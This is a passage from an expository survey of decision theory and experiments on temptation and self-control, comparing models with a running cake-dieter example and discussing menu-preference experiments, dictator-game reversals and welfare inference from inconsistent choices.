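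| {none, small, large} | none | 4 | 6 |

She expects to refuse cake whenever she has the option, and she does. She would still rather book a restaurant that serves none, because refusing is unpleasant. She values the menu {none} at 10 and {none, small} at 8, which reveals that the small slice tempts her. She values {small} at only 7, which reveals that she expects to resist when she can choose no cake. If she expected to give in, the option of no cake would be worth nothing to her.

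These numbers measure more than the order of her preferences because the options in the model include lotteries. She is indifferent between a menu worth 8 and a binding lottery that gives her no cake with probability 80% and the large slice with probability 20%. An observer who found this indifference could work out the cost of resisting the small slice without watching her eat anything.

### How this differs from present bias

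Economists more often explain the wish for commitment by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In the usual model, a person making a choice counts its later consequences at only a fraction β of their full value. Suppose the three options give the dieter pleasures of 0, 3 and 6 at dinner and later health effects worth 10, 4 and −6. Adding the two numbers for each option gives its commitment utility in the first table.

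If β is 0.6, the options are worth 6, 5.4 and 2.4 to her at dinner, so she refuses cake whenever she can. She foresees this in the morning, so the menus {none} and {none, small} are both worth 10 to her, and she would give up nothing to have the small slice removed. If β is 0.4, the options are worth 4, 4.6 and 3.6 at dinner. She would eat the small slice, so {none, small} is worth only 7 to her in the morning, and she would give up as much as 3 units of utility to have the slice removed. A present-biased person therefore wants commitment only if she expects to give in, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter may want it even if she is certain to resist.

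The difference between present bias and temptation matters for policy. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, imagine a government that takes part of each young worker's income and returns it in old age without interest. A present-biased worker who still saves something after paying the tax saves less than before and loses the interest she would have earned on the taxed money. A worker who is tempted to spend and finds it unpleasant to resist also loses the interest, but the scheme leaves her with less money to tempt her. If the interest rate is low enough, this benefit outweighs the loss, even though the scheme never stops her from spending what she wants. The two workers can spend and save the same amounts as each other, with or without the scheme, even though it harms one and benefits the other.

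Gul and Pesendorfer also draw on evidence about savings. In a simple market with present-biased people, each person holds only assets she can sell at any time or only locked assets. A locked asset can't restrain someone who also has ready money to spend, so she has no reason to pay extra for it. In reality, people who own houses and retirement accounts usually have bank accounts too. The self-control model allows this, because each dollar a person locks away makes spending a little less tempting. But people also buy houses to live in, so owning both kinds of asset is only weak evidence about temptation.

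### Consistent choices under temptation

In the model, temptation affects the dieter's welfare without producing any menu effect. The term max v(y) in the formula is the same whichever option she takes, so it cannot affect her choice. She always chooses the option with the highest u + v, and those sums are 10, 9 and 4 on every menu. Her choices therefore follow a single ranking and satisfy WARP. Adding the large slice lowers the value of her menu from 8 to 6, but she still chooses no cake.

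A person can therefore choose consistently and still be tempted. If the small slice had a temptation utility of 4 instead of 2, its sum would be 11 and she would eat it whenever it was available. An observer who saw only her dinners would wrongly conclude that she likes small slices best. Her choices from menus would all fit that conclusion, so to discover his mistake he would have to learn which restaurant she tried to book that morning.

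Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) note that this consistency depends on the independence axiom. Without the axiom, the cost of resisting a temptation may depend on what she has instead. Suppose each unit of temptation costs her 1.4 to resist if she has no cake, but only 1 if she has a small slice. From {none, small}, having no cake is worth 10 − 2.8 = 7.2 and the small slice is worth 7, so she has none. If the large slice is also available, having no cake is worth 10 − 5.6 = 4.4, the small slice is worth 7 − 2 = 5 and the large slice is worth 0. She now takes the small slice, which she refused before.

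### Models in which choices reverse

Noor and Takeoka (2015), in *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, explain this reversal by cravings. The sight of a large slice sets off a craving for sugar, which makes any cake harder to refuse. From menu A, the dieter chooses the option with the highest value of

u(x) + ψ · v(x),

where the weight ψ rises with the temptation utility of the most tempting option in A. Suppose the weight is 1 when the small slice is the most tempting option and 2 when the large slice is.

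| | None | Small | Large | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {none, small}, weight 1 | 10 | 9 | – | none |
| {none, small, large}, weight 2 | 10 | 11 | 8 | small |

She takes the small slice from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, which violates contraction consistency. If the weight stayed at 1, the last row would be 10, 9 and 4, and she would refuse cake from both menus. With a constant weight, the model reduces to Gul and Pesendorfer's.

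The large slice also harms her more than in the original model. She values a menu at the commitment utility of her choice minus the weighted self-control cost, so the first menu is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to her and the second is worth 7 − 2 × 2 = 3. She would give up 5 units to remove a slice she never eats from the menu. Her choices still satisfy WARP across any two menus with the same most tempting option, because the weight is the same for both.

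Noor and Takeoka use the same mechanism to explain a well-known violation of the lottery axiom. Many people take $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but take a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. This can happen if safety tempts them but their calmer judgement favours the larger prize. Dividing every chance by four makes the whole menu less tempting, so they follow their calmer judgement.

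Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2020), in *Willpower and compromise effect*, replace the cost of self-control with a limit. The dieter has a stock of willpower, w, and can choose x only if

max v(y) − v(x) ≤ w.

She takes the option with the highest commitment utility among those that meet this condition. With a stock of 3 units, she can refuse the small slice when it is the only cake available, because that requires 2. When the large slice is also available, having no cake requires 4 units, which is more than she has. Choosing the small slice still requires only 2, so she takes it.

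| Willpower stock | Choice from {none, small} | Choice from {none, small, large} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | large |
| 3 | none | small |
| 5 | none | none |

Only the middle row contains a reversal. With ample willpower she chooses according to u on every menu, and with very little she chooses according to v, so her choices satisfy WARP in both cases.

The large slice works as a decoy, and a seller can use a decoy deliberately. Masatlioglu and colleagues analyse a firm whose customers don't know that their willpower is limited. A customer signs a car rental contract expecting to take the economy car. At the counter, a luxury car tempts her so much that she can no longer choose the economy car, and she takes a mid-size one at a price she would not have agreed to in advance. The most profitable contract often includes all three cars, although no customer takes the luxury one. Customers with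 more willpower are better off, and the firm earns less from them.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had proposed in 2006 that self-control gets harder the more of it a person needs. Borah and Garg (2021), in *Torn between want and should*, summarise their model as an interaction between a long-run self and a series of short-sighted selves. The short-sighted self makes each choice, but the long-run self can influence it at a cost. When the cost is convex, meaning that each further unit of temptation costs more to resist than the last, choices can depend on the menu. In the cake example, let the cost of resisting a temptation gap of size a be a²/2. From {none, small}, having no cake is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and the small slice is worth 7, so the dieter has no cake. When the large slice is added, no cake is worth 10 − 8 = 2, the small slice 7 − 2 = 5 and the large slice 0, so the dieter switches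 to the small slice. A fixed stock of willpower is an extreme case of convex cost, with zero cost up to the limit and infinite cost beyond it.

In all of these models, the dieter struggles because resisting is hard. But in Borah and Garg (2022), *Reference-dependent self-control*, the psychological burden comes from giving in completely. She first eliminates one or more of the worst options by her commitment ranking, then takes the most tempting one left. From {none, small}, she must eliminate the small slice, so she has no cake. From {none, small, large}, she may feel that ruling out the large slice is virtuous enough and take the small one. Her standard depends on the best and worst options on the menu. If either gets better and neither gets worse, she still eliminates every available option she eliminated before, and perhaps more.

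### Observations that would separate the models

With the numbers used so far, the models make the following predictions for every menu of two or more options.

| | {none, small} | {small, large} | {none, large} | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gul and Pesendorfer | none | small | none | none |
| Noor and Takeoka | none | small | none | small |
| Convex cost | none | small | none | small |
| Elimination | none | small | none | small |
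| Willpower stock of 3 | none | small | large | small |

The reversal in the first and last columns counts against Gul and Pesendorfer's model but doesn't distinguish among the other four. It also doesn't show that temptation is involved, because Sen's polite guest, who loves cake but will not take the largest slice on the plate, would make the same four choices as the people in the three identical rows. To tell the dieter from the guest, an observer could ask each of them beforehand whether the host should take the large slice away. The dieter would say yes, but the guest would want it to stay so that she can politely take the small one.

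Only the willpower model produces a cycle in the table. The dieter chooses no cake over a small slice, a small slice over a large one, and a large slice over no cake. Two of the other models would produce the same cycle with different numbers. In Noor and Takeoka's, it appears if the large slice raises the weight to 3 instead of 2. Borah and Garg's 2021 paper gives an example of such a cycle with convex costs, using servings of cola. The elimination model excludes cycles because someone who uses it always follows her commitment ranking when choosing between two options. For the same reason, she never chooses the option she ranks worst on a menu, however tempting it is. A dieter who refuses a small slice but eats a large one when the only alternative is no cake would refute the elimination model, but not the other three.

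The models also differ on whether adding a healthier option can improve the dieter's choice. Suppose there is also a medium slice, with a commitment utility of 6.5 and a temptation utility of 2.5. In the elimination model, the dieter may rule out only the large slice from {small, medium, large} and eat the medium one. If having no cake is then added to the menu, her standard may rise, and she may rule out the medium slice too and take the small one. Borah and Garg prove that this improvement cannot happen in the models of Noor and Takeoka, of Masatlioglu and colleagues, or with convex costs. In those models, another option affects the choice between two slices only by raising the highest temptation on the menu, which can only push her towards the more tempting slice. Having no cake is the least tempting option, so it doesn't affect that choice. Borah and Garg point to an experiment on soft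 drinks in which adding a smaller size apparently led some people to drink less.

The elimination model can therefore violate the condition that Manzini and Mariotti found most of their participants satisfied. The dieter chooses the small slice over the medium one when only those two are available, the medium slice when the large one is added, and the small slice again when she can also have none. The other models allow the switch to the medium slice but not the switch back.

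The medium slice also helps to distinguish a limited stock of willpower from a rising cost of self-control. Suppose the dieter chooses no cake over a medium slice and, from a separate menu, a small slice over a large one. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, in their model, her choice from the combined menu can't rank below both of those choices in her commitment ranking. With all four options available, she must therefore choose either no cake or the small slice. The large slice is still the greatest temptation, and she had enough willpower to choose the small slice over it, so she can't now settle for the medium slice, which she considers worse than the small one.

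With the convex cost, she can choose the medium slice from all four options. She still chooses no cake over the medium slice (10 − 3.125 = 6.875 against 6.5) and the small slice over the large one (5 against 0). When all four are available, the medium slice is worth 5.375, the small slice 5, no cake 2 and the large slice 0. Noor and Takeoka's model gives the same result if the weight is 1.25 when the medium slice is the most tempting option. The test can therefore reject the willpower model in favour of the other two, but an observer can't do the reverse with a fixed, finite set of options, because Masatlioglu and colleagues show that for any such set some convex cost reproduces all the choices of a person with a constant willpower stock.

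An observer who can also learn how much the dieter values different menus can test in another way whether her willpower has a fixed limit. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest that such a limit works like a cost that is zero until she reaches it. If so, a dieter with 3 units of willpower can resist the small slice at no cost and would give up nothing to remove it from {none, small}. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, in Noor and Takeoka's, and with the convex cost, the dieter in the cake example would give up as much as 2 units to remove it.

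Noor and Takeoka's model and the convex-cost model are harder to tell apart, but they make different predictions about coin flips. If the large slice has a commitment utility of 2 instead of 0, the dieter is indifferent between no cake and the large slice in both models. Each option is worth 2 with the convex cost and scores 10 with Noor and Takeoka's weight of 2. If she can also toss a coin to decide between them, the coin flip has a commitment utility of 6 and a temptation utility of 2, halfway between the two options. In Noor and Takeoka's model it scores 6 + 2 × 2 = 10, so she is still indifferent. With the convex cost it is worth 6 − 2 = 4, because resisting half of the temptation has only a quarter of the self-control cost of resisting all of it, so she would pay a small fee to toss the coin.

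## Experiments on menus and self-control

The dieter's story makes three claims that can be tested separately: people pay to shrink their own menus, a temptation makes them worse off even when they resist it, and adding a temptation they don't choose can reverse their choice among the other options. Only such a reversal violates contraction consistency, and Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter never makes one. Most experiments test the first two claims, so they leave open whether temptation produces menu effects.

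### Paying for a smaller menu

Many people will commit to a limit on their future choices when it is free, but few will pay much for it. According to Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, 59% of participants in a 2015 experiment by Augenblick and colleagues favoured commitment when it was free, and almost none did when it cost 25 cents.

Dean and McNeill (2015) found no preference for commitment. Their participants ranked menus of work contracts and later chose a contract. A work contract may not tempt anyone, so this result isn't strong evidence against the models. It does suggest that people have no general preference for short menus, which would otherwise be a simpler explanation for commitment in other experiments.

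Sivashankar, Huseynov and Duke (2023), in *Temptation, Self-Control, and Consistency of Food Choices*, summarise a grocery experiment by Sadoff and colleagues (2015). About a fifth of the participants switched from their earlier choices, nearly all to less healthy food, and nearly a third chose to commit. Toussaert points out that those who committed were less likely to have switched, which is the opposite of what we would expect if present bias explained the demand for commitment. Similarly, Royer and colleagues (2015) found that the employees who committed to more gym visits tended to be those who already exercised often.

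This has at least two possible explanations. People who can resist may commit to avoid the effort of resisting, or people with the worst self-control may not know that they need help. A few other researchers have found that people who break their plans are slightly more likely to commit, so the pattern itself is not settled.

Sivashankar and colleagues ran a two-day online experiment with 141 students at an American university, who ranked the seven menus that can be made from three foods. In the preliminary analysis, students preferred the menus with only the healthiest food or only the unhealthiest food to the other five. Students who wanted only the unhealthiest food on their menu were not protecting themselves from temptation. They may have ranked their favourite food first, or disliked having to choose. A preference for a smaller menu is therefore weak evidence of temptation unless the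 experimenter knows what the person wanted to avoid.

### A tempting story and a tedious task

An observer can find out whether someone would resist a temptation she wanted to avoid only by watching her face it. This seldom happens outside a laboratory, because people who get the commitment they want never face the temptation. Toussaert solved this problem by carrying out participants' wishes only some of the time.

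At a New York University laboratory, her 120 participants spent 45 minutes watching an on-screen four-digit number that changed every second. At five unpredictable moments, they had to give the last number they had seen, and they earned $2 for each correct answer.

The experiment tempted participants with gossip. Before the task, each participant wrote down an incredible or strange event from her own life. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened the envelope containing it in front of everyone and looked surprised. Participants could read the story on their screens during the task, but those who did were paid for only four of the five answers. Other researchers, including Houser and colleagues, had used internet surfing as the temptation. Participants could surf just as well at home, but they would have had trouble finding this story elsewhere.

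Participants ranked three menus, with ties allowed:

- The no-story menu removed any chance to read the story and paid for all five answers.
- The story menu guaranteed that they would see the story and paid for four answers.
- The open menu let them decide during the task.

Each participant had a 50% chance of receiving the open menu regardless of her ranking. Otherwise, a lottery gave her one of the three menus, with chances of 50%, 30% and 20% for her first, second and third choices. Someone who ranked the no-story menu first and the open menu second therefore had a 65% chance of facing the choice she wanted to avoid. She still had a reason to rank the menus honestly, because ranking a menu higher made her more likely to receive it.

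Someone who was indifferent between two menus lost nothing by claiming a preference, so Toussaert also measured what participants would give up to replace a lower-ranked menu with a higher-ranked one. Some could offer up to 50 cents and others up to ten extra minutes of unpaid work. The two groups were similarly willing to give something up, so reluctance to spend money does not seem to have hidden much demand for commitment.

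Finally, Toussaert asked participants what they expected to do with the open menu. She asked each participant how likely they were to read the story, and separately paid $2 for a correct guess about another participant with the same ranking. She did not pay for the accuracy of participants' predictions about their own behavior, because that would have given them a reason to make those predictions come true.

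The table shows the main rankings, first as participants stated them and then after Toussaert adjusted them for willingness to pay. In the adjusted rankings, a participant counts as indifferent between two menus unless they would pay something for the higher-ranked one.

| Ranking of menus | Usual interpretation | As stated | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story, then open, then story | Tempted, but expects to resist | 35.8% | 23.3% |
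| No story, then open and story tied | Tempted, and expects to give in | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| No story and open tied, then story | Not tempted | 9.2% | 30.0% |
| Open first | Wants to keep options open | 34% | about 17% |
| No story, then story, then open | Would feel guilty choosing the story | 6.7% | 8.3% |

The people in the top row are self-control types, who want commitment even though they expect to resist temptation. Those in the second row fit the standard model of present bias. There are 13 possible rankings, so participants who answered at random would have given each one about 7.7% of the time. Confusion is also unlikely to explain the top row. Participants who misunderstood the menus should have given that ranking and its reverse about equally often, but only 4.2% gave the reverse, with the story menu first and the no-story menu last.

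The self-control types predicted their own behaviour well. Among the 87 participants who received the open menu, only one of the 27 self-control types read the story, compared with 15 of the other 60 participants (25%). With the adjusted rankings, one of the 16 self-control types read it, compared with 15 of the other 71 participants (21%). This second difference is not statistically significant because there are fewer self-control types.

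It is harder to establish that resisting the story took effort. Toussaert looked for signs of effort in participants' work, reasoning that people who have to suppress thoughts of a story will attend less to a changing number. Of the participants with the no-story menu, 52% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those with the open menu. But the lottery tended to give people the menus they preferred, and more careful workers may have preferred the no-story menu. After she controlled for this, the gap was still about 19 percentage points but only marginally significant.

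On three of her four measures of inner conflict, the loss was significant among people for whom reading the story would have gone against an earlier preference or expectation. Those people were less likely to read the story, so time spent reading doesn't easily explain their mistakes. But the experiment was too small to measure modest differences in performance reliably, and the result did not hold for the total number of correct answers.

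### Random indulgence

Dekel and Lipman (2012) raised a more basic objection to inferring self-control costs from menu rankings. They proved that any ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's model also fits a model of random indulgence, in which self-control has no cost but the person sometimes gives in to temptation.

The dieter in the cake example values the menu with no cake at 10, the menu with only a small slice at 7 and the menu with both options at 8, because she loses 2 by refusing the slice. But the same numbers fit someone who refuses the slice without effort one evening in three and eats it on the other two, since (10 + 7 + 7)/3 = 8. Both people would give up 2 units to remove the slice from the menu, but only the dieter dislikes refusing it.

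Toussaert's data on beliefs help separate the two explanations, because someone who expects random indulgence must think she might give in. Of the 43 participants who stated the self-control ranking, only one guessed that a person with the same ranking would read the story. When they rated their own chances, 28 said they were very unlikely to read it, 12 said quite unlikely, two were unsure and one said very likely.

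Those answers don't rule out an occasional lapse, so Toussaert also examined which of the 43 would pay most for commitment. If people want commitment because they might give in at random, its value is the chance of giving in multiplied by the loss from doing so, and those less sure they will resist should pay more. If they want it because resisting takes effort, those who find the story most enticing should pay more, even if they are certain they won't read it.

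Participants who said they were very unlikely to read the story would pay 15 cents on average to replace the open menu with the no-story menu, compared with 13 cents for those who were less certain. Interest in the story made a larger difference, since interested participants would pay 20 cents and the others 7 cents. The link with interest remained when Toussaert controlled for beliefs. If anything, participants who were more confident of resisting would pay more in that analysis.

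This favours costly self-control, but not decisively. Toussaert also estimated how much money each participant expected to lose by giving in, and the average was close to the average payment for commitment, so the size of the payments doesn't rule out random indulgence. The evidence against random indulgence is that participants who expected to lose more were not willing to pay more, but with 43 people, the study could have missed a strong link.

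Temptation was also easier to resist in this setting than it often is elsewhere. The experiment lasted less than two hours, the task demanded constant attention, and giving in had an obvious downside. Toussaert notes that researchers who follow people for longer, in places with more distractions, tend to find more broken plans and mistaken predictions. Her percentages are not estimates of how common self-control types are among dieters or smokers.

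### Unwanted information and free lunches

In *Temptation to Consume Information*, Roy-Chowdhury (2023) used Toussaert's method with a larger online sample and a delay of a day or two. American participants could claim a $4 bonus. For 15% of them, claiming it reduced a donation to charity by $15, but they didn't know whether they were in that group. About nine in ten took the money. In the second session, they could pay between 25 cents and $1 to open a virtual envelope and find out whether their choice had reduced the donation. They could no longer change their choice, so the information had no practical use.

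During the first session, participants ranked three menus for the second session: no envelope, an envelope that opened automatically, and a choice. They had to complete a short extra task to confirm each strict preference. Even so, 49% of the 662 participants in the analysis strictly preferred no envelope to both other menus. Most of them, 38% of the sample, ranked the choice second, as Toussaert's self-control types did. The other 11% were indifferent between the other two menus. Of those who ranked the choice second, 43% would also pay money to avoid it, which is about 16% of the sample.

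Half of the participants faced the choice regardless of their ranking. Only about 3% of those who had preferred no envelope paid to open it. The price helped them resist, but they had known about it when they asked for commitment.

Roy-Chowdhury used the time people spent on the decision page to measure how hard it was to resist. People who had been indifferent between the choice and automatic opening took 18 seconds on average, compared with 13 seconds for those who had ranked the choice second. This fits the model, in which the indifferent group expects either a harder struggle or a greater chance of giving in. Among people who wanted to avoid the choice, those who took ten seconds longer were willing to pay about 70% more for commitment.

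But slow decisions can have other causes. The slowest group, at 26 seconds, had ranked the menu offering a choice first and the other two menus equal. They were probably undecided rather than struggling against temptation. Several other participants explained that an offer of the envelope would prolong their guilt about taking the bonus. For them, the reminder might be unpleasant even if they felt no urge to accept the offer.

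Participants' comments also suggest that both costly self-control and random indulgence can lead people to avoid the choice. Among those who explained why they wanted to avoid it, about half seemed to dislike having to decide, and about half seemed to fear that they would open the envelope. Roy-Chowdhury's model allows for both motives.

Krawczyk and Woźny's *An experiment on temptation and attitude towards paternalism* used people's gratitude to look for evidence that resisting temptation is unpleasant. The experiment offered a free lunch of either a burger, which people in a pre-test considered tastier and more tempting, or turkey, which they considered healthier. Each participant decided whether another person must eat the burger, must eat the turkey or could choose, and how much to reward someone else for making each of these decisions for her. She also picked a dish if she had the choice,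 and could commit to a dish for a future session.

The reward matters because the restriction applies to a lunch she is about to eat. A present-biased person wants to restrict her future self, but when the burger is in front of her, she wants to be able to take it, so she should resent someone who removes it. A person who finds resisting unpleasant should be grateful even then, because its removal spares her the struggle. Krawczyk and Woźny found a sizeable minority who rewarded restrictions highly. This group largely overlapped with those who restricted others and with those who committed themselves.

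They conclude that costly self-control explains this better than present bias. The overlap supports their conclusion, although a participant might also reward a restriction because she takes it as a sign of concern for her health. Other researchers have found weaker links between what people want for themselves and what they want for others. Krawczyk and Woźny cite an experiment by Uhl (2013), in which similar proportions of people imposed a commitment on themselves and on others, but the two tendencies were uncorrelated. In another, by Le Lec and Tarroux (2015), participants typically preferred to have unwanted websites removed from their own menus but offered larger menus to other people.

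### Reversals and the option of taking money

There is very little direct evidence that an unchosen temptation reverses a person's choice between the other options. The experiments with the story, the envelope and the lunch could not have produced such a reversal, because each offered only one alternative to the temptation. In the story experiment, for example, participants could only read the story or not read it.

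The same is true of the experiments on calorie labels by Huseynov, Palma and Ahmad (2021), in *Does the magnitude of relative calorie distance affect food consumption?*. In a laboratory, each participant made 40 choices between two snacks of the same type, brand and serving size but different calorie counts, and had to eat the snack she had picked in one randomly drawn choice. In a restaurant, participants chose between two meals 86 times. Calorie information made people 3 to 10 percentage points more likely to choose the lower-calorie option, but a larger calorie difference between the options offset about 3 points of this effect.

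Huseynov and colleagues treat the difference in calories as a measure of temptation, citing Noor and Takeoka's idea that self-control depends on the menu. But a snack with more calories is a different option, and perhaps tastier. Someone with a fixed ranking could prefer a light yoghurt to a regular one and an extra-creamy yoghurt to both. To find a reversal, an experimenter would have to offer the light and regular yoghurts, then add the extra-creamy one and see whether anyone switched from light to regular.

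Sivashankar and colleagues used three foods, which is enough to test whether adding a food changes people's choices, but the "choice reversals" they studied are departures from an earlier plan. They found no effect of their treatments on these departures. They also describe a 2022 study in which Liu and colleagues found that people ordered less food from a narrow menu than from a broader one. That could be a change in self-control, or it could be the compromise effect, if a broader range makes a larger order look moderate.

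The closest experiments to a direct test are on generosity. In the dictator game, one person decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. Noor and Takeoka describe a version by the economist John List in which the dictator started with $10 and the recipient with $5. The dictator could give any amount up to $5, and the average gift was $1. When List also let dictators take $1 from the recipient, few did, but giving fell substantially and the average gift dropped to zero.

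A dictator who gives $1 when she can only give, but leaves the money alone when she can also take, violates contraction consistency, because she could have left the money alone on both menus but did so only on the larger one. If the share of givers fell by more than the share who took the dollar when taking was allowed, the share who did neither must have risen, which also violates regularity if the groups were comparable.

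The dictators who did take the dollar may have been consistent. Someone who ranks taking $1 first, giving $1 second and leaving the money alone third would give when she can't take and take when she can. This ranking is odd, because a person with a steady concern for the recipient should put leaving the money alone between the other two, but it is a single ranking and satisfies contraction consistency. The difference between odd and inconsistent preferences matters for interpreting *Dictator game giving* (Bardsley 2008), which found that the option of taking a partner's money can reverse people's generosity. Contraction consistency allows people to switch from giving to taking, because taking is the new option.

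Noor and Takeoka suggest that temptation explains the fall in giving. The dictator thinks she ought to share but feels an urge to be selfish, and the chance to take money strengthens that urge. She resists taking money but no longer gives any. This explanation requires that she find taking more tempting than keeping her money, yet think it so much worse that she resists it even with weakened self-control. That is possible, but Noor and Takeoka call the results only "suggestive".

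The option to take may instead change what it means to give nothing. When the dictator can only give, keeping all her money is the most selfish choice, and she can avoid it by giving $1. When she can also take the other player's money, keeping only her own shows restraint. On this account, she is like Sen's guest, who avoids the largest slice of cake on offer, and her self-control is the same on both menus.

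Bardsley argues that the gifts may be an artefact of the experiment and do not reveal a concern for other people that exists independently of the setting. A participant whose only options are gifts of various sizes may infer that the experimenter expects her to give something. Adding the option of taking removes that hint. If so, she learns from the menu what other people expect of her, much as the diner learned about the kitchen from the frog's legs.

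The fall in giving is good evidence that some choices depend on the menu, but it is weak evidence that temptation is the cause, because the other explanations fit it too. The explanation in terms of meaning seems at least as plausible, since it doesn't assume that most dictators felt an urge and resisted it.

Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator giving when recipients can opt out*, describe giving in the dictator game as very sensitive to the option of taking, and try to reduce this effect by making the game less abstract. Their four treatments vary whether dictators can take money and whether potential recipients can decline to play. The right to decline may change what the dictator's choice means, since a recipient who stays in the game has accepted some risk of losing money.

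Other economists have begun to treat moral choices as problems of self-control. Caliari and Soraperra (2025), in *Dishonesty*, study planning, temptation and self-control in dishonest behaviour, and Figueroa and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of a self-control problem to giving. A test for reversals in dishonesty would need at least three options. Someone who tells the truth when the only alternative is a small lie might tell the small lie when a large one is also possible. As with giving, the reason could be either that the large lie tempts her or that it makes the small one seem harmless.

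Experimenters could separate these explanations by testing whether dictators want the option of taking removed, as the dieter wants the tempting option removed and Sen's guest does not. A dictator who fears her own selfishness should pay to remove it, while one who gives only to avoid the most selfish act should pay to keep it.

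## Inferring preferences when choices depend on the menu

Suppose an observer has seen the dieter choose twice. From {none, small} she chose no cake, and from {none, small, large} she chose the small slice. He wants to know whether she prefers no cake or the small slice, perhaps because he will be ordering dessert for her. No single ranking fits both choices, so he has to assume something about why adding the large slice changed her choice.

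### Three readings of the same two choices

He may think that the large slice weakened her self-control by raising the weight ψ in Noor and Takeoka's formula, u(x) + ψ · v(x). He doesn't know her utilities or the weights (ψ₁ for the shorter menu and ψ₂ for the longer one), but her choices tell him that

u(none) − u(small) > ψ₁ · [v(small) − v(none)]

u(none) − u(small) < ψ₂ · [v(small) − v(none)].

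The weights are never negative, and adding an option cannot lower them, so both lines can hold only if the small slice is more tempting than no cake. The first line then implies that u(none) is greater than u(small), which means that she judges no cake to be better than the small slice before temptation arises. The large slice must be the most tempting option, since adding it raised the weight. She still chose the small slice over the large one, so she judges the large slice to be the worst of the three.

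The observer may think instead that the chooser learned something about portion sizes from the longer menu. Suppose she is happy to eat less than a normal portion but no more. Having no cake is worth 6 to her, and the small slice is worth 8 if it is less than a normal portion and 2 if it isn't. When she sees only the small slice, she thinks the two cases are equally likely, so the slice is worth 5 on average and she declines it. When she also sees a large slice, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the small one is less than a normal portion. The small slice is now worth 7.4 on average, so she takes it. On this reading, the choice from the longer menu is the better guide to her preferences.

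A third possibility is that she doesn't notice everything on offer. In the attention model of Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, removing an option she overlooked would not change her choice. Removing the large slice does change it, so she must have noticed that slice. She took the small slice anyway, so she prefers small to large. The two choices reveal nothing else about her preferences. She may prefer no cake to the small slice but forget, when she sees two slices, that she can decline. Or she may prefer the small slice to no cake but overlook it when there is no large one beside it.

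| What the large slice does | What the two choices reveal |
|---|---|
| Strengthens temptation | none above small, small above large |
| Shows what a normal portion is | small above none, small above large |
| Changes what she notices | small above large |

The three readings agree only that the small slice is better for her than the large one.

### Ranking options without a model

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule that doesn't require the observer to choose among such readings. The observer ranks x above y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available. Suppose she also refuses the large slice when the only other option is no cake, and when the only other option is the small slice. Then he ranks both no cake and the small slice above the large slice. He doesn't rank no cake against the small slice, because she has chosen each when the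 other was available.

P* has no cycles if the observer knows her choices from enough menus. Suppose that x P* y, y P* z and z P* x, and offer her all three. With all three available, x rules out y, y rules out z, and z rules out x, which leaves her nothing to choose. Since she has to choose something, the cycle is impossible. The same argument works for a cycle of any length, provided the observer knows what she would choose from the menu that contains all its members. Bernheim and Rangel therefore assume that he knows her choice from every finite menu. If he has seen only her choices from pairs, P* can cycle just as those choices can.

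The rule also never ranks anything on a menu above the option she chose from it. Among all the rankings with this property, P* makes the most comparisons. If another such ranking puts y above x, then she never chose x from a menu containing y, which is what y P* x means.

Bernheim and Rangel defend leaving options unranked with an example loosely based on an experiment with jams. A shopper takes strawberry jam when only one other flavour is available, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Buying nothing may be best for him, since he chose it from the full range, or strawberry may be best, since he chose it over every alternative when the choice was easy. We can't tell which from his choices alone.

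This caution means that P* may rank very few pairs of options. More data can only remove comparisons, because a single contrary choice is enough to eliminate one. In practice the problem may be small. Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, applied two model-free approaches to standard laboratory and field data sets and found that these approaches typically left little ambiguity about what to select from each menu.

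But an unambiguous ranking can still be wrong. Masatlioglu and colleagues show this with a supermarket example, to which product names have been added here. A shopper likes cereal bars best, then muesli, then oats, then cornflakes, but she visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. The shop puts cornflakes and oats there whenever it has them. Muesli and cornflakes come in big boxes that don't fit in the same aisle, and cereal bars go in the first aisle only if there is room after the shop has placed everything else.

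| In stock | First aisle | She takes |
|---|---|---|
| Muesli and cornflakes | cornflakes | cornflakes |
| All four | cornflakes, oats | oats |
| Muesli, oats and bars | muesli, oats | muesli |
| Muesli and bars | muesli, bars | bars |

She never takes muesli when the shop has cornflakes, so P* ranks cornflakes above muesli, although she likes muesli more. The attention model correctly ranks muesli above cornflakes. When cornflakes sell out, she switches from oats to muesli, so she prefers oats to cornflakes. When oats sell out too, she switches from muesli to bars, so she prefers muesli to oats, and therefore muesli to cornflakes.

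Bernheim and Rangel can reply that she was mistaken about what was on offer. They allow an observer to set aside choices made under a false idea of the menu, and to use evidence other than choice to identify such choices. Suppose someone picks x when she hears the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room turns out to have been too dark to read in, the observer should go by her choice of x. This amendment is reasonable, but it requires the observer to know something about how she chooses after all.

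Another difficulty is that choosing an option can differ from receiving it. Sen's garden-party guest is too polite to take the most comfortable chair, so P* ranks it last, and a host who followed P* would give her a worse one. In later work on the act of choosing, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky warn that economists can mismeasure welfare when preferences depend on the choice set.

### Modelling how choices go wrong

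In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2012) assume that a person has an underlying ranking that reflects her welfare, and that irrelevant circumstances distort it. The observer proposes a distortion function D, which lists, for each underlying ranking, all the rankings that a person with that ranking might display. He then looks for the underlying rankings that could have produced all the behaviour he observed. If there are none, he rejects D.

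In their main example, someone chooses from menus of a, b and c, always presented in alphabetical order. Her choices fit the ranking c, a, b on Mondays and a, c, b on Fridays, so P* leaves a and c unranked. But suppose she takes the first option she finds good enough, her standards vary by day, and she takes the best option if none is good enough. On Mondays she passes over a to reach c, so a is not good enough and c must be better. She goes back to a when the only alternative is b, so b is not good enough either, and a is better than b. Her underlying ranking is therefore c, a, b. On Fridays she chooses a over c only because she sees a first and her standards are lower.

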